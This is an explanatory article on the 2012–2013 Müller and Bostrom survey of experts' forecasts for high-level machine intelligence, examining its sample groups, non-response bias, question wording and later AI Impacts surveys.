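# The 2012–2013 Müller and Bostrom survey on high-level machine intelligence and its critics

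## What the survey was and why it was done

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people, most of them AI researchers, to predict when machines would be able to do most human jobs, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and whether the outcome would be good or bad for humanity. The invitations went to four groups (participants in two sets of conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of highly cited AI authors), and 170 people responded through an online form. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040, and on average respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Bostrom used the results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and in 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran his own survey to challenge them.

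Müller and Bostrom both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which Bostrom directed. Müller also held a post at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg helped them formulate the questions, and Ilias Nitsos built the web form, sent out the emails and did the first analysis of the data. Müller had already been organising conferences on the theory of AI. Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before 2000, had outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. They put both their names on the survey invitations and told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's book.

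Müller and Bostrom ran the survey because opinion about superintelligent AI was split and they wanted to know how views were distributed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they wrote that some people feared superintelligent AI would arrive within a few decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the question or regarded it as science fiction. The field's history helps to explain the split. The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and promises of human-level machines within a few decades soon followed. By the time of the survey, most AI researchers worked on specific scientific and engineering problems and kept general intelligence as a distant guiding idea. A small minority pursued it directly, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). People could therefore argue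 about superintelligence for years without learning much about what the rest of the field thought.

Müller and Bostrom also wanted to compare the answers with those from earlier polls: one that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, one at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, and those in Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel's *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) and Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They hoped that someone would later repeat the exact questionnaire to see how views had changed. In July 2014 they put a version online for the general public, titled *Questionnaire*.

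Müller and Bostrom's stated aim was to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions, and they said that readers should take the results with some grains of salt. A survey can accurately report what researchers believe about the year 2040 even if those beliefs are badly wrong. Müller and Bostrom knew that predictions about AI had a poor record and tend to fall about 25 years in the future, whenever they are made.

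Müller and Bostrom still concluded that people should study the possible impact of superintelligence before it was too late, since the experts thought it likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. That argument can hold even if the dates are well off, but only if the respondents' opinions count as some sort of evidence. Müller and Bostrom then offered a more modest version that does not depend on the survey, saying they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. Even someone who trusts every number in the survey can doubt that research done so early would be of much use.

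### The milestones

The survey asked respondents to estimate when high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, would arrive. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine intelligence able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". The definition concerns only what the machine can do, so it need not be conscious or work the way a brain does. It has to match an ordinary worker in most professions, not the best surgeon or lawyer. A program that defeats every human at chess falls far short of HLMI because it can only play chess. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine with HLMI would very likely pass the classic Turing test, in which a computer tries to seem human in conversation.

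Researchers have used the abbreviation HLMI for more than one thing. In their 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom used it for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. "Virtually all" is a higher bar than "most" in the 2012–2013 definition, but the 2011 definition covers only cognitive tasks, while human professions include nursing and bricklaying. The dates from the two polls therefore refer to slightly different events. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used the 2012–2013 definition unchanged in his own survey, which he reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

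Superintelligence lies well beyond HLMI. Bostrom's 2014 book used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The older essay defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and Etzioni used that wording in his 2016 poll. Under either definition, the machine has to do far more than replace a typical accountant. Most of the fear and disbelief concerned this later stage.

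Müller and Bostrom presented an intelligence explosion as one way that HLMI might lead to superintelligence. Designing computer systems is a human profession, so machines that could do it about as well as people might design somewhat better machines, which might then design better ones still, perhaps at an increasing pace. The definition of HLMI does not imply that this would happen, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress would then be slow even with machines doing the work. The questionnaire therefore had separate questions for the two steps. Respondents first gave years for HLMI and then, supposing that HLMI existed, estimated how likely superintelligence was within two years of it and within thirty.

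### How to read the answers

Walsh explained that because the date of HLMI is very uncertain, the form asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist, rather than for a single year.

A hypothetical roboticist filling in the form in 2013 might give 2025 as her 10% year, 2045 as her 50% year and 2100 as her 90% year. She thinks a surprise breakthrough could bring HLMI by 2025, but gives this only one chance in ten. She thinks HLMI is as likely as not to exist by 2045, and she would be surprised if it were still missing in 2100. Her answers put a 40% probability on HLMI arriving between 2025 and 2045, another 40% on its arriving between 2045 and 2100, and 10% on a later date or never. The same answers could make her sound like an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on whether someone quotes only her 10% year or only her 90% year.

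Now suppose that four colleagues give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2060 and 2300. Adding her answer makes the list 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060, 2300. The median is the middle entry, 2045. The mean is the sum of the years divided by five, which is 2094. The one remote answer makes the mean later than the year four of the five people gave. If the last colleague had entered 5000, the latest year the form allowed, the mean would be 2634 and the median would still be 2045. Remote answers can only raise the mean, because nobody can put HLMI much earlier than the present, but people can put it far later. The real answers show the same pattern, with a median 50% year of 2040 and a mean of 2081.

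Neither figure is a share of respondents. In the example, three of the five people, or 60%, gave a 50% year no later than 2050, so they think HLMI is at least as likely as not by then. One of them may think it nearly certain. It would be wrong to report from this that the group sees a 60% probability of HLMI by 2050.

This sort of confusion began as early as 2014, when the first short paper on the survey was summarised in the *Annotated Table of Contents* of *AI Matters*, the newsletter that printed it. According to the summary, nearly one third of the experts had strong concerns about the negative impact on humanity. That figure comes from the average probability, 31%, that respondents gave to bad and extremely bad outcomes combined. It doesn't show how many respondents were seriously worried, because the average would be the same if all 170 had entered 31% or if 53 had been certain of a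 bad outcome and the other 117 had ruled one out. The summary also said that the experts predicted machines would surpass human intelligence before 2080. The nearest result in the paper is 2075, the median year by which respondents gave a 90% chance of HLMI, rather than of machines surpassing human intelligence, and this leaves a 10% chance of a later date.

Another difficulty is that most of the people invited did not answer. Of 549 people, 170 responded, a response rate of 31%. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. The US National Academies explain that its size depends on both how much the two groups differ and how many people don't reply, so a response rate alone cannot show whether a result is accurate. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, gives readers of polls the same advice in *Response Rates Overview*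 (2022).

### Chronology

In November 2012 Müller and Bostrom sent invitations to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki more than a year before. In December they announced the poll at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, and they carried it out about ten days later. They invited members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence in April 2013 and the hundred most-cited living AI authors in May.

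The results came out in 2014, in Bostrom's book and in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), a three-page paper in the August issue of *AI Matters*. The full chapter followed in 2016 in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, which Müller edited. Some writers, including Walsh, date the chapter to 2014, when a preprint became available.

In March 2016, Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had his one-question poll sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni's question, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.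 Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears below their reply.

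## The four groups and the people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom contacted nearly everyone in the same way. They emailed each person a personal link to a one-page form, sent a reminder to those who had not answered within ten days, and sent a last reminder ten days after that. The form accepted answers only through these links, so outsiders were very unlikely to take part. The groups had little in common, and some knew Müller and Bostrom much better than others did.

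### The four groups

The 88 people in the PT-AI group had taken part in the conference "Philosophy and Theory of AI", which Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Based on the list of speakers, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the group as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and people from other fields such as cognitive science. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on the Web and philosophy, and a number of these did not reply, perhaps because they felt that the questions had nothing to do with them. In all, 43 people (49%) answered.

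The AGI group consisted of 111 people who attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence (AGI-12) and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted AGI-12 and organised the other, and only seven people came for the impacts conference alone. The great majority did technical work. They also shared the conviction that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence. They had heard about the poll at the meeting, and 72 of them (65%) answered.

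EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, had about 250 members and admitted only published AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get the members' individual addresses, so they sent the request and the reminders to the association's mailing list. Only 26 people answered, about 10%. Etzioni later complained about this group in particular.

For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom started from Microsoft Academic Search's ranking of artificial intelligence authors by all-time citations. They removed the authors who had died, continued down the list until they had a hundred living ones, and searched the web for their professional email addresses. The people on the list worked mostly in technical AI, and many were in the United States. They were older and more senior than the average academic, as one would expect from a ranking by total citations, since older papers have had more time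 to be cited. Of the hundred, 29 answered.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of invitations | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | | |

Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences in response rate to whether people knew of them. The conference-goers did, while most of the Greek researchers and top-cited authors had probably never heard of either man. In the two conference groups combined, 58% of people answered (115 of 199), compared with 16% in the other two (55 of 350).

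The groups also differed on which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in a computer, while nobody in TOP100 did. This was the only significant difference between the groups on that question.

### What pooling does

Most people who quote the survey use the pooled sample, which counts each of the 170 responses equally. A group's weight therefore depends on how many of its members replied. The AGI group received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 42% of the responses. Participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted supplied 68%. Unsurprisingly, the pooled median 50% year, 2040, is also the AGI group's median. The medians of the other three groups fall between 2048 and 2050.

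If the Greek researchers had answered at the same rate as the AGI group, about 162 of them would have responded, making up more than half of the enlarged sample. AGI researchers had the largest share of the actual sample because they were keen to answer, not because Müller and Bostrom intended it.

The pooled sample also counts some people twice. Several people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom sent each of them a single invitation but counted their answer once for each group. A philosopher who had been to Thessaloniki in 2011 and to Oxford in 2012 would therefore appear in both the PT-AI and the AGI results. This is reasonable when comparing groups, but in the pooled figures it gives extra weight to anyone on more than one list. It also means that the 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people, though Müller and Bostrom did not say how many fewer. They could not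 track who had answered in the Greek group, because the mailing list gave them no individual links.

The respondents rated their own expertise from 0 (none) to 9 (expert). The average was 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the questions in the survey, so they felt slightly less expert on the field's future than on its present. Müller and Bostrom published these averages only for the whole sample. Self-ratings are also hard to compare across fields, because a philosopher's 6 in technical AI may not mean the same as a programmer's 6.

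Of the 170 responses, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, 14 from psychologists and cognitive scientists, 10 from mathematicians and physicists, 6 from engineers outside computer science, and 3 from biologists and neuroscientists. Another 9 came from other disciplines, and one respondent had no home discipline. Since 37% of the sample came from outside computer science, "AI experts" describes the sample as a whole only loosely. It did include prominent AI researchers. Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Tom Dietterich and Richard Sutton are among the respondents who signed their remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the conference's website.

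### The oversampling charge

In 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized Bostrom's sample on his blog, Slate Star Codex, while discussing a new survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. They had written to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 responses. Alexander liked that their survey, unlike Bostrom's, "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". (He disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.) Grace's respondents had put human-level AI at 2062 under one wording of the question, against 2040 in the earlier survey. Alexander thought the most likely reason was that Bostrom's sample included people from "wackier" branches of AI research, and he pointed out that TOP100, its most mainstream group, had given 2050, a bit closer to Grace's result.

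On these figures, the make-up of the sample explains less than half of the gap. Replacing the pooled sample with TOP100 moves the date by ten years and leaves a gap of twelve. Alexander mentioned the difference in the questions as another possible cause. Grace's question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than matching a typical human in most professions.

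He also counted the philosophy conference among the wacky gatherings, which seems unfair with regard to dates, because the complaint about early dates applies to the AGI group. The people in Thessaloniki tended to doubt that AI would progress easily, and their median 50% year was only two years earlier than that of the top-cited authors.

J. Mark Bishop, who answered the survey, had raised a similar worry in the comment box. He suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists working in AI. But most of the AGI group did technical work and still gave the earliest median, so including more engineers would not necessarily have reduced such a bias. The AGI group differed from the others in its commitment to general AI as a goal.

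AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect such researchers to be too optimistic. People who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers also work on the problem closest to human-level AI, so they may know more about it than anyone else. The survey cannot show whether an early date from them reflects bias or knowledge.

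AI Impacts tried to estimate an upper limit on this selection bias. For *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, its researchers sorted a collection of individual predictions by the kind of person who made them. AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty years among the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the typical gap, roughly two decades, as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection, because greater expertise or wishful thinking could explain part of the gap. The AGI and TOP100 medians differ by ten years, well within that limit.

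The simplest way to answer the objection is to use only the TOP100 group's answers. Muehlhauser (2015) did this in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, his evidence review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He thought that most surveys of AI timelines had at least one of three problems: most participants were not AI scientists, they were mainly researchers or enthusiasts devoted to human-level AI, or they were not chosen by an objective criterion. His examples of the third problem were a survey of attendees at the 2006 Dartmouth conference and an informal survey of people the economist Robin Hanson happened to ask. TOP100 was the only survey he knew of that avoided all three.

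The Greek group is not bad by these standards either, since its members were published AI researchers and most had no evident stake in AGI, but nine in ten of them did not answer. TOP100 also has the clearer rule for membership, although that rule measures past influence on the field, not skill at predicting its future.

Relying on TOP100 reduces the evidence to 29 people. Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the survey every three or five years, try hard for a higher response rate and perhaps extend the list to the 300 most-cited authors. Both of AI Impacts' summaries of the survey also misstate the TOP100 medians. Müller and Bostrom reported 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the three probabilities, but the summaries give 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the medians for the pooled sample, so the top-cited authors wrongly appear to have the same medians as the respondents overall.

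### Refusals and the follow-up

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was among those who did not answer. He had published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and he gave a keynote talk at the Thessaloniki conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of how all work in AI had failed, and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission and called it characteristic.

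Dreyfus stayed out because of the opinion the survey was trying to measure, and a refusal of this kind harms a survey more than a failure to reply from someone who is too busy. The form had a box marked "never" for each probability, and if he had ticked all three, his view would at least have appeared in the counts. The invitation to TOP100 had even urged people to answer if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

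Some sceptics did take part. One anonymous respondent commented that AI would make no worthwhile progress until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. Tom Ziemke said that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible, and that not everyone did. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. These responses do not show how many other sceptics ignored the email.

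Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to detect bias. They left out the AGI group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek group because they did not know which of its members had answered. One person from PT-AI and two from TOP100 then answered.

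Müller and Bostrom did not publish the three answers, only how far they lay from the mean and the median of each group. The years are easy to recover. The two TOP100 latecomers, for example, had an average 50% year 47 years earlier than the group's mean of 2072, which makes it 2025. They were also 25 years earlier than the group's median of 2050, which again makes it 2025. The same sums for the other figures give these results:

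| Late answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 (average of two), worked out from the mean | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |
| TOP100 (average of two), worked out from the median | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |
| PT-AI (one person), worked out from the mean | 2031 | 2083 | 2245 |
| PT-AI (one person), worked out from the median | 2031 | 2103 | 2249 |

The TOP100 figures agree exactly, but the PT-AI figures differ by 20 years for the 50% year and by 4 for the 90% year. Both calculations should give the same person's answer, so the published differences probably contain an error. The 20-year discrepancy would disappear if the PT-AI respondent's 50% year was 35 years later than the group's median, not 55 as printed.

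Müller and Bostrom said they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. Their conclusion is slightly too favourable to the survey, because one of the three late answers does support the worry. They described the late answer from the PT-AI group as earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. The median is the fairer comparison, because a few very distant dates had pulled the mean far into the future, and this person expected HLMI at least 35 years later than the median.

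The two from TOP100 point the other way, since on average they thought HLMI 90% likely by 2030. Muehlhauser, who mentioned only these two, thought they were some evidence against bias, though not much. They are very little evidence. If exactly half of the silent authors had a 50% year before 2050, two picked at random would both have one that early a quarter of the time. If only a third did, it would still happen one time in nine. These two were also not picked at random, since they answered a personal appeal that the other 15 ignored. Someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would presumably have been among those 15.

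### How far the missing answers could move the result

The survey cannot establish whether most of the hundred top-cited authors thought HLMI at least as likely as not by 2050, because only 29 of them answered. The median 50% year among those 29 was 2050. The median of 29 answers is the fifteenth in order, so at least 15 people gave 2050 or an earlier year. If exactly 15 did, the true share of the hundred could be as low as 15%, if all 71 non-respondents would have given a later year or ticked "never", or as high as 86%, if all of them would have given 2050 or earlier.

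Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the medians and reported how many there were only for the whole sample, not for each group. If all seven people who answered "never" for the 50% year were in TOP100, the group's median comes from 22 answers, and only 11 of them need to have been 2050 or earlier. The range would then run from 11% to 82%. But if several people answered exactly 2050, more than 15 would qualify and both ends would move up. The range is 71 points wide in every case because 71 people did not answer. It would be about 90 points wide for the Greek group and 35 for the AGI group.

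Neither extreme is believable, because each would require all 71 non-respondents to agree on something that divided the 29 respondents almost evenly. A more realistic assumption is that people who expected HLMI by 2050 were somewhat more likely to answer. In a simple case, 15 of the 29 respondents (52%) expected HLMI by 2050 and 14 expected it later. If the early group was one and a half times as likely to reply, it made up about 42% of the full hundred. If it was twice as likely, its share was 35%, and if three times, 26%.

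The claim about "most" top-cited authors therefore fails if those who expected HLMI early were even 10% more likely to answer. Only a much stronger bias would overturn the weaker claim that a substantial minority of top-cited authors saw at least a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. The weaker claim may be enough for anyone deciding whether the subject deserves attention.

### Hiding the topic and paying for answers

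AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys, and its researchers worked hard on this problem. For the 2023 survey, they collected 20,066 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

One precaution was to keep the topic vague. Müller and Bostrom's emails named Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, whereas Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told recipients only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". This wording would have given someone like Dreyfus less to object to and been less of a draw for someone worried about extinction. But their emails also linked to earlier surveys and gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could still work out the topic.

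Few people left the survey once they saw it, which suggests that the content did not put people off. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts offered a reward to one random group of 1,003 addresses and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered the reward answered at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Müller and Bostrom offered no payment. Payment gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to reply, and these are the people a survey about superintelligence is most likely to miss.

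Then there was the matter of checking who had stayed silent. Where Müller and Bostrom had pressed 28 people for their opinions, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person on the list. That last figure might seem to bode ill for a group like TOP100, but among those who did answer, the number of citations had no significant effect on when they expected HLMI. (The 2023 survey used a harder definition, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.)

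This check covers far more people than the earlier follow-up, but it cannot show what matters most, which is whether the people who did not answer held different views. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with equally many citations may disagree completely about superintelligence, and if the doubtful one deletes the email, public information will not reveal that doubt.

### The dispute over the 15% response rate

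The precautions did not satisfy everyone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the 2023 survey might have been biased toward alarm. In January 2024, commenters argued in more detail under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the forum post that announced the results. A commenter called lilly doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could reveal much, arguing that many AI researchers were not very concerned about risk and might never have opened it.

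Grace and colleagues defend the rate as normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The commenter objected that 26% is well above 15% and that few other surveys pay participants anything like $50. A more basic weakness in the defence is that low response rates may be typical of large surveys and still leave them all open to the same bias.

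The commenter also pointed to medical journals, some of which expect response rates above 60%. Of the four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013, only the AGI group, which critics trust least, would meet that standard. PT-AI, EETN and TOP100 would fall short. A survey with a high response rate captures the opinion of the people on its list, but they may still be the wrong people to ask.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the commenter how large the bias might be. In the 2023 survey, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano reasoned that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true figure would be about 20%. He found such a strong effect implausible, given that the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences between demographic groups were around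 1.5-fold, and an effect of that size would put the true figure between 30% and 50%. The commenter replied that such bias was impossible to rule out, and mentioned a computer science professor whose colleagues seemed less worried than the survey suggested.

Christiano's method is more useful than a fixed threshold, but his reassurance applies poorly to Müller and Bostrom's survey. It depends on recipients not knowing the survey's topic, and these recipients knew it.

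Grace returned to the dispute in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Enthusiasts and activists cannot have produced that figure by turning out in large numbers. But it does not account for people who stay away on principle. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not answered, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected it to feed advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other expected it to draw attention away from systemic problems and toward long-term risks. Neither objection is quite the one Dreyfus had, but both people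 stayed out of the survey because of their opinions.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on what to try next. The commenter proposed writing to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. If 30% replied, this would cost $120,000, less than the 2023 payments of roughly $138,000. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Christiano thought a smaller sample with higher pay would be a good way to measure the bias, and in the *FAQ* Grace suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

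## How the questions were worded

Every respondent saw the same web page, which contained a one-sentence definition of HLMI, four questions about the future of AI, three about the respondent, and a box for comments. Müller and Bostrom kept it short to get a high response rate. A number of respondents commented on how hard it is to formulate good questions on this subject, while far fewer mentioned the difficulty of prediction.

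### Why they coined a term

Müller and Bostrom worried that the wrong term would discourage some people from responding. They expected resistance to "human-level intelligence" because it is unclear what counts as intelligence, or whether minds and machines can be ranked on a single scale. Terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the survey to particular groups and opinions. They wanted to avoid even "artificial intelligence" and "cognitive system". They therefore defined their milestone by the work a machine can do and called it "high-level machine intelligence", a term they hoped would be neutral.

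A test based on behaviour lets people who disagree about the nature of thought answer the same question. For example, a philosopher who denies that a computer could ever understand a tax return can still estimate when a computer will be able to prepare one as well as an accountant.

Müller and Bostrom carried out the plan only in part. The form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and its opening lines addressed researchers in that field. The 2011 poll had used the same abbreviation, and anyone who remembered that poll could have read the older meaning into the form. When Müller and Bostrom wrote up the results, they said that experts expected AI systems to "reach overall human ability" by 2040–50. Overall human ability is close to the notion they had kept out of the questions, and it goes further than doing most jobs as well as a typical human.

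### "Most professions" and "a typical human"

One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded this person to answer anyway. The complaint was reasonable, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner, so a machine could perform surgery very badly and still match one. Most respondents presumably thought of a typical surgeon instead, but the form did not specify this.

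Müller and Bostrom conceded a different problem. In hindsight, they thought it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most", and whether they had in mind most professions or "the professions most working people do". In an economy with ten professions, shop assistants, drivers and farm workers might make up 60% of the workforce. A machine that could do only those three jobs would cover most workers but not most professions, while a machine that could do only the other seven would cover most professions but just 40% of workers. Respondents may also have disagreed about how many professions count as "most". One may have estimated when a machine could do just over half of all professions, and another when it could do nearly all of them, and the last few could take decades.

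The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a machine that did a bookkeeper's work for a thousand times the wage would qualify. Read strictly, it requires a single system that can carry out most professions, which would rule out a large collection of specialised programs even if together they could replace the same workers. It is also unclear whether the professions are those of 2012 or those that people will have when such a machine exists.

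The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much longer definition to close such gaps. For a survey in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute also settled who would decide, by asking when more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The TOP100 group had also given 2050, but for a machine that needed only to match a typical human in most professions.

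It is hard to say how much a more demanding definition of machine intelligence delays the predicted date. There is some indication in the 2009 poll by Baum and his colleagues, which Müller and Bostrom summarise, because the same 21 people dated several milestones. Their estimates for a 50% chance were 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The first and last dates are only fifteen years apart, but the respondents were participants in an AGI conference and may have been unusually ready to believe that one step would quickly lead to the next.

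### The research approaches and the dates

The first question asked for the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of seventeen options, including artificial neural networks, cognitive science, faster hardware, swarm intelligence and whole brain emulation. They could also choose methods that were still unknown, or answer that no method would ever contribute.

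Müller and Bostrom described the list of approaches as an eclectic mix and attached little significance to the particular options. They mainly wanted respondents to think about what reaching HLMI would involve before giving a date, which they hoped would improve the predictions. They also wanted to see whether people who favored one approach expected HLMI sooner than people who favored another, and found no relevant pattern.

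It is unknown whether the list improved the dates respondents gave, or changed them at all. Reading sixteen possible routes to HLMI might have made it seem closer, while being reminded how little anyone knew about some of them might have made it seem further off. Müller and Bostrom could have tested this by omitting the question for a random half of respondents, but they asked everyone.

For the second question, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they didn't have to forecast events such as nuclear war. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". In their 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked people to assume only that no global catastrophe would halt progress. "Major negative disruption" seems to cover more than that, perhaps including a long depression that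 leaves little money for research. The wording is less clear about a government ban on advanced AI, which would leave most of science alone and which its supporters would hardly call negative. Respondents who expected a ban had to decide for themselves whether to take it into account.

The assumption also makes every date in the survey conditional. Suppose someone gives 2050 as her 50% year but also sees a 20% chance that a disaster will disrupt science and prevent HLMI by then. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2050 is 50% of the remaining 80%, or 40%. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom report a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 without stating the condition, so people who read only the abstract will take the dates for unconditional forecasts.

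Respondents picked each year from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000 in one-year steps. The organisers of the 2006 Dartmouth conference had offered bands, the last of which was "more than 50 years", so a participant who expected success in 60 years gave the same answer as one who expected it in 600. The longer menu avoids this problem and does not steer respondents toward a middle band, but it also allows very distant years, which distort the mean.

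The menu for each probability had a box marked "never" beside it. Ticking the box at 90% means that the probability will never reach 90%, not that HLMI will never exist, so someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of eventually arriving should tick it. Only a tick at 10% indicates strong doubt that HLMI will ever exist.

### Superintelligence and its effects

In the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the probability that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years and within thirty years of that point. They chose whole percentages from a menu that started at zero.

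The body of the paper has "every human", but the copy of the online form in the appendix has "any human". Most readers would take both to mean that the machine beats even the best person in the profession. "Any" can also mean "some human or other", which would be much easier to satisfy, but that reading is unnatural here. All the respondents saw the same form, so their answers cannot show whether the choice of word mattered.

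The gap between this question and superintelligence is wider. The word does not appear in the question, which requires machines to greatly exceed humans only in most professions, while Bostrom's definition requires this in virtually all domains. A machine far better than every accountant, lawyer and programmer but bad at carpentry and diplomacy might meet the question's condition without being superintelligent by that definition. Müller and Bostrom report that experts expect superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, but they base this on answers about the weaker condition.

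The fourth question again assumed that HLMI would exist and asked how positive or negative its "overall impact on humanity, in the long run" would be. Respondents divided 100% among five options: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". The form showed the running total in green if it equalled 100% and in red otherwise.

The question is about the impact of HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom present the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Someone who feared mass unemployment once machines could match ordinary workers might have put 30% on "on balance bad" without considering superintelligence. Others will have assumed that superintelligence would soon follow and judged the two together, and readers cannot tell from the answers which respondents did so.

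Only the worst option came with an explanation, "existential catastrophe", in brackets. The form did not define this term, which comes from Bostrom's own field and covers both human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI Impacts' later surveys, starting with the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst.

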